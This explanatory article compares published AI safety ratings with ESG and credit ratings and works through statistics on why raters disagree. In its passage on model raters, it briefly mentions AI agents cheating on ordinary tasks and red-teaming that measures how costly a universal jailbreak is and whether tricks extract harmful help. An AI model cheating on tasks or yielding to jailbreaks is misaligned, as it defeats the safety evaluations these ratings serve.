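# Why independent AI safety ratings disagree, and what the disagreement among ESG ratings suggests

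## What AI safety, ESG and credit ratings are

An AI safety rating is a published score, grade or rank for how safely an artificial intelligence company behaves or an AI model performs. The rater is the organisation or person that publishes the rating, and does not own the company or model being rated. University groups, nonprofits, companies and one researcher working alone have published such ratings since 2023. Their ratings sometimes rank the same companies in different orders.

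Investors have dealt with conflicting ratings for much longer. Credit raters judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and they agree closely with one another. Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance agree far less, and economists have measured how much they disagree and why. The economists' methods can also help explain why AI raters disagree.

### How raters arrive at a rating

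Whatever the subject, a rater has to choose what to cover, collect evidence, score it, combine the scores and publish the result.

To choose what to cover, a rater decides which companies to rate and on what. Safety is too broad to score directly, so the rater splits it into categories and then into indicators, which are single observable items. Governance and accountability is one category in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its indicators include how much of its whistleblowing system a company makes public and how well the whistleblowing policy matches international best practice. To select companies, the institute starts from Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability. It then checks which companies are still investing in frontier systems and includes at least one each from North America,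 Europe and Asia.

Most of the evidence about companies comes from the companies themselves. They publish safety policies, research papers and model cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran before release. The Future of Life Institute also draws on news reports and outside test results, and in April 2026 it emailed the companies a 35-question survey. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked each company to write a report on its own disclosures. When a company did not, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Raters of models can produce their own evidence by sending a model thousands of requests and recording what it does.

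Some indicators take almost no judgement to score, such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The quality of a policy is harder to score. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, uses a scale with seven levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines them. A policy gets 0% on an item it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for exemplary treatment, with further steps at 25%, 75% and 90%. One researcher scored three of the four categories, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The Future of Life Institute gives its evidence to seven outside experts, who each assign one letter grade per category and grade only the categories that fit their expertise.

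The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one item, each w is the weight the rater gives that item, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a company scores 80% on governance and 20% on identifying risks. With equal weights, it gets 50% overall. With weights of 0.75 for governance and 0.25 for identifying risks, the same company gets 65%.

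SaferAI sets a weight for every indicator and counts its four categories equally. The Future of Life Institute sets no weights within a category and lets each expert decide which indicators matter most. It converts the experts' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them for each category. It then averages the categories to get the overall grade.

The last step is publication, and raters differ in how much of their evidence and reasoning they disclose. Stelling and colleagues published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and indicator. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence its experts saw and the averaged grades, but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

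### Credit ratings and ESG ratings

Modern credit ratings began in 1909, when John Moody published a manual that graded American railroad bonds by letter for investors who had no practical way to study each railroad's accounts. Poor's Publishing, Standard Statistics and Fitch introduced their own ratings over the next fifteen years, and in 1941 Poor's and Standard Statistics merged to form Standard & Poor's, now S&P. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still dominate the business. They rate companies, governments and individual bonds. The S&P scale runs from AAA for the strongest borrowers to D for those in default, and ratings of BBB- or higher are called "investment grade". Many pension funds and insurers have rules that limit what they may hold below that grade.

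A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will pay what it owes on time. Moody's also considers how much lenders would get back after a default, an amount that can eventually be measured too. After some years, anyone with the records can check whether borrowers with low ratings defaulted more often than those with high ones.

ESG ratings grew out of research for churches, charities and other investors who had ethical objections to, say, tobacco or arms and needed to know which companies to avoid. The Ethical Investment Research Service (EIRIS) began supplying such research in Britain in 1983, and KLD followed in the United States in 1988. The label "ESG" came into use in 2004 through a United Nations initiative, and mainstream fund managers took up the ratings afterwards. According to MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, investments worth an estimated $30 trillion relied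 in some way on ESG information by the late 2010s, 34% more than in 2016. Chief executives also use the ratings to compare their companies with others.

MIT Sloan describes research that compared five ESG raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Vigeo-Eiris, Asset4 and RobecoSAM. Larger firms bought these businesses and several of the names are no longer used, which can make the literature confusing. MSCI bought KLD, Morningstar bought Sustainalytics, Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris, S&P bought RobecoSAM's ratings business, and Thomson Reuters bought Asset4, whose scores later carried the name Refinitiv.

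ESG ratings are not tied to a single event the way credit ratings are tied to default. A rater may look at greenhouse gas emissions, staff turnover, human rights and lobbying, and a company can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Some raters score a company's effect on society and the environment, while others score how much money the company could lose over environmental and social problems.

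AI safety ratings are closer to ESG ratings in this respect. A "safe" company might be one whose current products refuse to help someone build a weapon, or one with a credible plan for keeping control of far more capable future systems. Raters can test the first today, but they have to judge the second from plans, research and governance because it concerns events that have not happened.

### The AI raters

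AI safety raters may score companies, documents or models. A company rating covers conduct, including how the company governs itself, what it discloses and how it treats employees who raise concerns. A document rating is based on the text of a policy, not on whether anyone follows it. A model rating is based on how the model behaved in tests. Credit raters similarly rate both a borrower and its individual bonds, and a well-secured bond can have a higher grade than the company that issued it.

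The distinction affects when a score should change. Once a developer replaces a model, the old model's score no longer describes what most customers are using. A policy's score applies until the company rewrites the policy. A company's grade can change for either reason, or because of a lawsuit or a military contract.

**Companies.** The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of these ratings. The institute published the first edition, which covered six companies, in November 2024. It lists further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest edition grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" here means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

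One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, created AI Lab Watch, announcing it in April 2024 in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) and rebuilding the scorecard from scratch the following year (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, 2025). The new version listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting a model from theft, and gave each of seven companies a percentage for how far it had taken them. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores describe the industry at that time.

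The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on openness, which overlaps with safety but is not the same. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton run the index and published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In the latest edition, they scored 13 companies from 0 to 100, using 100 indicators of what the companies disclose about their data, their models and how people use those models. They revised the indicators for that edition and made several harder to satisfy.

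SaferAI, based in France, rates safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their AI. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024, many companies promised to write one. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of the twelve that had done so. They used 65 indicators in four categories (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance) and scored each from 0 to 100%.

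SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes an early scale that ran to 5. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for later narrowing the evidence to frameworks. A framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company tried once and dropped. Larger companies also publish more, which could bias the comparison in their favour, and model cards vary in depth even within one company. SaferAI published new ratings in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and most recently updated them in July 2026.

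**Models.** Three newer raters test the models directly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with four models and plans to add new ones as developers release them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable trick that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A higher figure means a better-defended model.

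Gray Swan, an AI security startup, opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It tests each new model release on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and reports a separate percentage for each. One percentage is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, and another is the chance that a single attempt to extract help with biological weapons succeeds. In its first week, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers do not end up training their models on them.

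Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, started its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. It includes both because a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe but be useless (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four of the five sets of tests behind the index were already public, and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when someone uses common tricks to get an answer.

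| Rater | Who runs it | What it rates | How often | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Nonprofit, with a panel of seven experts | 9 companies | Twice a year; latest July 2026 | A+ to F |
| Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch | One person | 7 companies | Unmaintained since September 2025 | 0–100% |
| Stanford CRFM, Foundation Model Transparency Index | University researchers | 13 companies, on transparency | Three editions since 2023; latest December 2025 | 0–100 points |
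| Stelling and colleagues, for SaferAI | Nonprofit | 12 companies' safety frameworks | Updated since 2024; latest July 2026 | 0–100% |
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | Nonprofit | 4 models' safeguards | Since July 2026, as new models appear | Estimated dollars to defeat |
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Startup | 78 models | Since December 2026, with each new release | A percentage per benchmark |
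| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Company | 56 models | Since December 2026, on a live leaderboard | One combined score |

In practice, ratings of companies, documents and models overlap. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, but it judges documents in its safety frameworks category, using indicators that SaferAI developed, and includes models' results on public safety benchmarks in its current harms category. A model's rating can also cover the filters around the model. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developer's service, so any filters the developer has added affect the score. It runs downloadable models on its own machines without such filters, because an attacker could do the same.

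The raters' lists of companies only partly overlap. The French developer Mistral appears in the latest Future of Life Institute index, but Stelling and colleagues could not score it because it had published no safety framework. They scored Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, which the institute does not cover. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear in all four ratings of companies and documents, so any comparison across all four is limited to these five.

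## How far credit and ESG raters disagree, and why

Five companies are too few to show much about why raters disagree, but ESG raters have scored thousands of the same companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) uses the ratings of six ESG raters, and all 709 indicators underneath them, to measure how far the raters disagree and how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

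The six raters were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo-Eiris), S&P Global (formerly RobecoSAM), Refinitiv (formerly Asset4) and MSCI. The main analysis uses ratings from 2014, the year with the most companies scored by all six. That sample has 924 companies, while the raters' full lists covered between 1,665 and 9,662. Every rater gave the 924 a higher average score than the companies on its full list, so weaker performers are under-represented in the sample.

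KLD listed each company's strengths and weaknesses but published no overall score. The researchers calculated an overall score by subtracting the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths, as most academic users of KLD's data do. They then put all six ratings on one scale by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores, a measure of how widely they spread. A score of +1 therefore means a company is one standard deviation above that rater's average.

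### How closely the raters agree

A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Across the fifteen pairs of ESG raters, the correlation averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with the highest between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG. The average was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores.

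Even with correlations at this level, raters can differ greatly over a single company. Another rater scored some companies in Sustainalytics's top tenth below average. In the December 2020 draft of the article, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) counted the companies that all six raters placed in their top fifth. They found 15, whereas perfect agreement would have produced about 184 and random scoring fewer than one. All six placed another 23 companies in their bottom fifth. The disagreement did not come from a few outliers, or from one industry or region. All six raters rated Heineken highly and Apple in the middle, but they differed widely over Intel and AT&T.

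Credit raters agree far more closely than ESG raters. Berg and colleagues converted the letter grades from a 1998 study by Jewell and Livingston to whole numbers and calculated a correlation of 0.99. MIT Sloan gives the same figure for Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

The 0.99 correlation needs some care to interpret. Letter grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so treating the step from AA to A as equal to the step from BB to B is a simplification. Correlation also ignores constant gaps, so if one rater graded every borrower a step lower than another did, their correlation would still be 1.

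Other data show a smaller gap. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026), a study of ESG disagreement, cites a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which one rater's scores explained 13% of the variation in another's for ESG ratings and nearly 82% for credit ratings. These percentages are R² values. With two raters, R² is the square of the correlation, so they correspond to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.91. The size of the gap depends on the raters and companies sampled, but it is wide either way.

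### Separating the causes

Two raters may give the same company different scores because they cover different subjects, because they score the same subject differently, or because they disagree about which subjects matter most. Berg and colleagues call these scope, measurement and weight divergence. Usually all three are present, and a reader cannot tell from the difference between two overall scores how much each contributed.

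To separate them, the researchers needed categories that applied to every rater, because each rater had organised its indicators differently. Refinitiv had 282 indicators and Moody's ESG had 38. The researchers listed all 709 indicators from the six raters and grouped those that described the same attribute, regardless of the method or data behind them. The "Water" category, for example, contained eleven indicators, including measures of water use, water recycling and discharges into water.

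Sixty-four categories contained indicators from at least two raters. All six raters had indicators in only ten of these, including labour practices, product safety and supply chains. More than 90 indicators had no counterpart at any other rater, so each became its own category.

A rater's score for a category is the average of its indicators in that category. The researchers assumed that a weighted sum of these category scores would roughly reproduce each rater's overall ratings. The raters' official weights applied only to their own categories, so the researchers had to estimate weights for the new categories. For each rater, they chose the weights that minimized the sum of squared differences between the weighted sums and the actual ratings across the 924 companies. They ruled out negative weights because they knew in advance whether a high value on each indicator was good or bad.

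The estimated formulas accounted for 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and between 90% and 99% for the other five raters. KLD had the best fit, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had built its overall score by simple addition and subtraction. MSCI had the worst because it uses different weights in different industries. Within a single industry, the same kind of formula accounted for well over 90% of the variation in its ratings. More flexible methods, including neural networks, improved the fit for MSCI but not for the others. It therefore seems safe to assume that most of these raters use a weighted sum.

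The treatment of missing data is more debatable. When a rater had no information about a company in some category, the researchers entered a zero, in effect assuming that the company performed badly.

With the weights in hand, they could compare any two raters, A and B. For category j, let aⱼ be A's score and uⱼ its weight, and let bⱼ and vⱼ be B's score and weight. A third set of weights, wⱼ, is a compromise between the two raters. The researchers found it by fitting a single set of weights to both raters at once, using only the categories that both cover. The difference between the two ratings then splits into three terms:

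A's rating − B's rating = scope + measurement + weight

scope = Σ uⱼaⱼ (over categories only A covers) − Σ vⱼbⱼ (over categories only B covers)

measurement = Σ wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) (over shared categories)

weight = Σ [(uⱼ − wⱼ)aⱼ − (vⱼ − wⱼ)bⱼ] (over shared categories)

Σ means "add up". The scope term covers everything that only one of the raters looked at. The measurement term uses the same weights for both raters, so any difference comes from their scores. The weight term is the remainder, and it grows as the raters' own weights move away from the compromise weights. Adding the three terms cancels the compromise weights and leaves the original difference.

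### A worked example

Suppose A covers labour practices, water and lobbying, while B covers only labour practices and water. Zero is an average score. The raters score the first company like this:

| Category | A's score | B's score | A's weight | B's weight | Compromise weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | −1 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Water | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 3 | – | 0.2 | – | – |

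A's rating is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. B's rating is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8. A rates the company well above average and B rates it well below, a difference of 1.8.

The scope term is A's lobbying score times its weight, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The measurement term is 0.5 × (−1 + 2) + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 0.9, because A scored the company one point higher than B on both shared categories. Water adds nothing to the weight term, since both raters weight it at 0.4. Labour practices add (0.4 − 0.5) × (−1) − (0.6 − 0.5) × (−2) = 0.3, because the company did badly on them and B gives them more weight. The three terms add up to 1.8, the difference between the two ratings.

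We can't tell from one company what drives disagreement in general, so suppose there are four. A gives the second company 2 for labour practices, 1 for water and 1 for lobbying, and B gives it 1 for labour practices and 2 for water. The third and fourth companies have the same scores as the first and second, respectively, but with the signs reversed.

| Company | A's rating | B's rating | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Difference |
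|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The correlation between these two raters is 0.42, near the bottom of the range for the real ones.

Berg and colleagues summarise the differences across companies by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a sum equals the sum of each term's covariance with the total, where covariance measures how far two quantities move together. The share due to scope is therefore:

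scope share = covariance(scope, difference) ÷ variance(difference)

The shares for measurement and weight are calculated in the same way. In the example, the variance of the difference is (1.8² + 0 + 1.8² + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.62, and the covariance of scope with the difference is (0.6 × 1.8 + 0 + 0.6 × 1.8 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.54. Scope therefore accounts for a third of the divergence. Measurement accounts for half and weight for the remaining sixth.

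Both raters give the second company the same overall rating, even though they disagree about its labour practices and water use and only one of them considers lobbying. These differences happen to cancel out, so the company adds nothing to any of the shares. The shares describe only what contributes to the net difference between overall scores, not everything the raters disagree about.

### What drives the disagreement among ESG raters

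Averaged over the fifteen pairs of real raters, 56% of the divergence came from measurement, meaning that raters gave the same company different scores in the same category. Scope contributed 38% and weight 6%.

In one example from the 2020 draft, Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold 0.52 and KLD rated it −1.10. The estimated formulas accounted for 1.60 of the 1.62 difference, with 0.77 coming from measurement, 0.42 from weight and 0.41 from scope. Executive pay alone made up about a third of the total difference, because KLD scored the company much lower on it. KLD also scored the company lower on business ethics but higher on indigenous rights. Unlike KLD, Refinitiv considered taxes, resource efficiency and the board of directors.

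The averages cover very different pairs of raters:

| Pair | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Moody's ESG and S&P Global | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably drew on similar data, so they differed mainly in what they covered. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both had long lists of indicators that overlapped a lot, so they differed little in scope but had more categories on which their weights could differ. A negative share, like the −10% for S&P Global and MSCI, means that differences in weight tended to offset the other differences between the two ratings.

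MSCI has a large effect on the overall result. About half of its 68 indicators are "exposure scores", which show how relevant an issue is to a particular company. Water shortages, for example, matter more to a drinks maker than to a bank. No other rater had an equivalent, so the researchers treated exposure scores as categories that only MSCI covered, which added to scope divergence. But they note that these scores in effect set a separate weight for each company, so some of what they count as scope could reasonably count as weight. In the ten pairs of raters without MSCI, measurement accounts for an average of about 67% of the divergence, scope for about 23% and weight for about 10%.

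Raters have different priorities, even though weight accounts for only a small share of the divergence. KLD gave most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG gave most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. The 2020 draft also contains a simpler calculation of how far each source moved a typical pair of ratings, whether apart or together. Measurement moved them by 0.54 standard deviations, scope by 0.48 and weight by 0.34. Weight's effect is not trivial by this calculation, but its share of the net divergence is small because it often moves ratings in the opposite direction to measurement and scope.

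An investor who cares only about water may face more disagreement among raters than one who uses overall scores. Average correlations were 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for environmental performance as a whole. Disagreements over separate categories partly cancel when a rater combines them. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG was negative, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

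Measurement differences affected the overall ratings most in climate risk management, product safety, corporate governance, corruption and environmental management systems. Raters also differed sharply over employee turnover and environmental fines, but these categories had so little weight that the disagreement barely affected the overall ratings.

### How far the shares depend on the categories

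The boundary between scope and measurement depends on how the researchers group the indicators. One rater might judge labour practices by how many employees leave each year, and another by how many lawsuits employees bring. If the researchers put both indicators under "labour practices", any difference between them is measurement divergence. If they treat "employee turnover" and "labour lawsuits" as separate categories, the same difference becomes scope divergence. In the worked example, splitting labour practices and water this way would turn the whole 1.8 into scope divergence, even though neither rater had changed any scores.

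Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the raters and attributed all of the divergence to scope. They rejected that option as unrealistic, since raters who count staff departures and raters who count lawsuits are both trying to assess how a company treats its workers. As a result, "measurement" covers two kinds of disagreement. Raters may disagree about the facts, or they may have chosen different facts to represent the same subject. The first suggests an error, while the second can be a reasonable difference of opinion, much like a difference in scope.

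To test their grouping, the researchers repeated the analysis with 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which writes disclosure standards for companies. Measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. An increase would be expected, because broader categories group more unlike indicators together. Measurement was also the largest source in 2017 data that excluded KLD.

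A different statistical method gave a less clear ranking. The researchers predicted one rater's score from another's and checked how much the prediction improved when they added information about scope, measurement or weight. In the 2020 draft, one rater's score alone accounted for 34% of the variation in another's, and adding all three kinds of information raised this to 84%. Scope and measurement each added 14 to 35 percentage points, depending on what was already included, while weight added 1 to 4. The published article also describes scope and measurement as equally important under this method.

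The shares also changed as the research developed. An early version, which MIT Sloan summarised, covered the five raters other than MSCI, and their average correlation was 0.61. In that version, measurement accounted for 50.1% of the disagreement, scope for 36.7% and weight for 13.2%. In the published figures for the same five raters, measurement accounts for about 67%, so adding MSCI cannot explain the change. Revisions to the method, the categories or the sample must have had a sizeable effect.

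The main finding still holds that measurement and scope both contribute a lot to the net divergence, and weight contributes much less. Whether measurement contributes far more than scope or about the same depends on the method, which limits how precisely anyone should quote the finding.

### What other researchers found

An earlier study had suggested that differing definitions only partly explain the disagreement. Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, compared six established raters of companies' social responsibility and found little agreement. Agreement remained low even after they adjusted for the raters' stated differences over what social responsibility includes. The researchers concluded that the ratings had low validity, meaning that they were poor measures of what they were supposed to measure.

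Chatterji and colleagues distinguished "theorization" (what a rater decides to measure) from "commensurability" (whether raters get consistent results when they measure the same thing). Scope and weight together correspond to theorization, and measurement divergence is a failure of commensurability. Chatterji and colleagues had only a small part of the indicators behind each rating, so they could show that both problems existed but not how much each contributed. Berg and colleagues had the full set and could measure each contribution. The two studies used different methods and partly overlapping groups of raters, and reached compatible conclusions.

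Six raters are also a small part of the market. *Peer Groups Matter* counted more than 140 ESG raters worldwide in 2022. Its title suggests another possible cause of disagreement, which is that raters may compare the same company with different peer groups, or sets of similar companies. An airline with fairly efficient aircraft might score well against other airlines but poorly against railways, so two raters could give it different scores from the same emissions figure. In Berg and colleagues' scheme, this would probably count as measurement divergence, since both raters cover emissions. Peer groups may therefore help explain the 56%.

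Berg and colleagues offer other explanations for measurement divergence, including a rater effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a company influences its scores on separate categories. They are less concerned about differences in scope and weight, because investors have different values and a choice of raters with different priorities may suit them. They consider measurement divergence the real problem because they think ratings should ultimately rest on facts that anyone can check.

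### Why credit raters agree more

Credit raters all forecast default, which everyone can eventually observe. This gives them a common standard for decisions that ESG raters have to make by judgement.

Credit raters can use past defaults to decide what to cover. A rater that is unsure whether to consider a company's lobbying can check whether lobbying has helped to predict defaults, and leave it out if it has not. Past defaults can also indicate how much weight to give a company's debts compared with its profits. Raters may begin with different rules, but those with poor rules will forecast defaults poorly, which gives them a reason to change. Over the years, this should make their methods more similar.

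An ESG rater has no such test, because no future event will show how many tonnes of carbon dioxide are as bad as one workplace death, or whether tax avoidance belongs in the rating. The answers depend on values, which differ from person to person. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, concludes that the lack of a single measurable outcome will keep ESG ratings from converging.

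Credit raters all forecast whether borrowers will default, but they could agree almost perfectly and all make the same mistake. Only a comparison with actual defaults can show how good their forecasts are.

Another reason credit raters agree is that they work largely from financial accounts, and accounting standards have had about a century to mature and converge. ESG reporting is much younger. Companies choose among competing standards, many of them voluntary, and have wide freedom over what to disclose. When a company does not publish a figure, raters look for substitutes. Florian Berg gave MIT Sloan the example of a company that does not release the number of women in its management. A rater will use some other indicator, which may not reflect what the company is doing.

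Better disclosure would probably not remove all measurement divergence either, because ESG raters sometimes disagree about facts that are already public. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both recorded whether a company had joined the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary agreement on responsible business, and their data had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.59 for whether the chief executive and the chair of the board were different people, even though this is easy to find in public records and requires no view about sustainability.

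## How far AI safety ratings disagree

In July 2025, three raters issued scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI within five days. AI Lab Watch's scorecard was current as of 13 July. On 17 July, the Future of Life Institute published the second edition of its index and SaferAI published new ratings of safety frameworks, as TIME reported.

The timing does not match perfectly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 24 June and finished grading in early July, so its scores leave out xAI's release of Grok 4. But the companies had little time to change between ratings, so this is the best week for comparing the raters.

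### Three ratings of the same five companies

| Company | Future of Life Institute (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |

All three raters put Anthropic first among the five companies, and they agreed on which company was ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs. Each rater disagreed with the other two on one of the remaining pairs. Only AI Lab Watch put DeepMind above OpenAI. Only SaferAI put Meta above DeepMind, because it scored only written commitments. Only the Future of Life Institute put xAI above Meta.

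The raters also agreed that no company was doing well, a kind of agreement that correlations don't measure. The institute's best grade was a C+, SaferAI rated no company better than "weak", and AI Lab Watch gave its top-scoring company 27%.

The three scales have different units, so the size of the disagreement is easier to see in standard deviations from each rater's average for the five companies, the scale that Berg and colleagues used for ESG ratings:

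| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| OpenAI | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.00 | −0.80 | 0.69 |
| Meta | −1.21 | −0.51 | −1.04 |
| xAI | −0.92 | −1.09 | −1.25 |

The raters nearly agree on Anthropic. They disagree most about DeepMind, which AI Lab Watch rates well above average and SaferAI rates well below, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

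### Calculating the rank correlations

A rank correlation measures how closely two raters order the same companies. The usual version, Spearman's, is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. The differences are:

| Company | Institute and SaferAI | Institute and AI Lab Watch | SaferAI and AI Lab Watch |
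|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Google DeepMind | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| xAI | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

For the institute and SaferAI, the calculation is 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ 120 = 0.70.

These correlations are sensitive to small differences in score. The institute gave both xAI and Meta a D, and their scores differed by only 0.17. If their order had been reversed, the institute's correlations with SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would both have been 0.90. In a ranking, that gap counts the same as the 0.54 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

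Correlating the scores instead of the ranks takes the size of the gaps into account. The correlations are 0.86 for the institute and SaferAI, 0.92 for the institute and AI Lab Watch, and 0.68 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. Their average is 0.82, compared with 0.54 for the ESG raters. There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI safety raters agree more than ESG raters do, which would undercut the idea that they have the same problem.

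### How often chance would do as well

Five companies can finish in 120 different orders. If one rater's order is fixed and the other's is random, it is possible to count how many of the 120 would produce a given correlation:

| Rank correlation | Orders that reach it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or higher | 14 | 11.7% |
| 0.80 or higher | 8 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 or higher | 5 | 4.2% |
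| 1.00 | 1 | 0.8% |

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. None of the three pairs of raters meets that standard. To meet it, two raters would need a correlation of at least 0.90, which means they could disagree at most about the order of two companies ranked next to each other.

The three ratings together are better evidence than any two. Their average rank correlation is 0.73. If one ranking is held fixed, the other two can be ordered in 14,400 ways, and 217 of these (1.5%) give an average at least that high. Three independent raters would therefore be unlikely to agree this much by luck.

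The strength of the agreement is still very uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.70 across five companies has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.98. For the ESG average of 0.54 across 924 companies, the interval is 0.49 to 0.58. The AI raters' true level of agreement could be well above or well below that of ESG raters.

The correlations describe exactly how the raters ordered these five companies that week, and the five include most of the best-known American developers. But any estimate of how much AI safety raters agree in general, or will agree next year, is uncertain because it extrapolates from only five companies.

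### How the scores have changed

The Future of Life Institute has the longest series of scores. In its first edition, in 2024, DeepMind was second with 1.55, behind Anthropic on 2.13, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. OpenAI passed DeepMind in the next edition, a change that the institute put in the headline of its press release (Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The overall scores since then are:

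| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The top three have kept their places, and Anthropic's score has barely changed. The companies below them have moved more. In December 2025, xAI in fourth place was only 0.07 points ahead of Meta in sixth. Meta then gained 0.22 and rose to fourth, while xAI lost 0.52 and dropped to seventh. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half.

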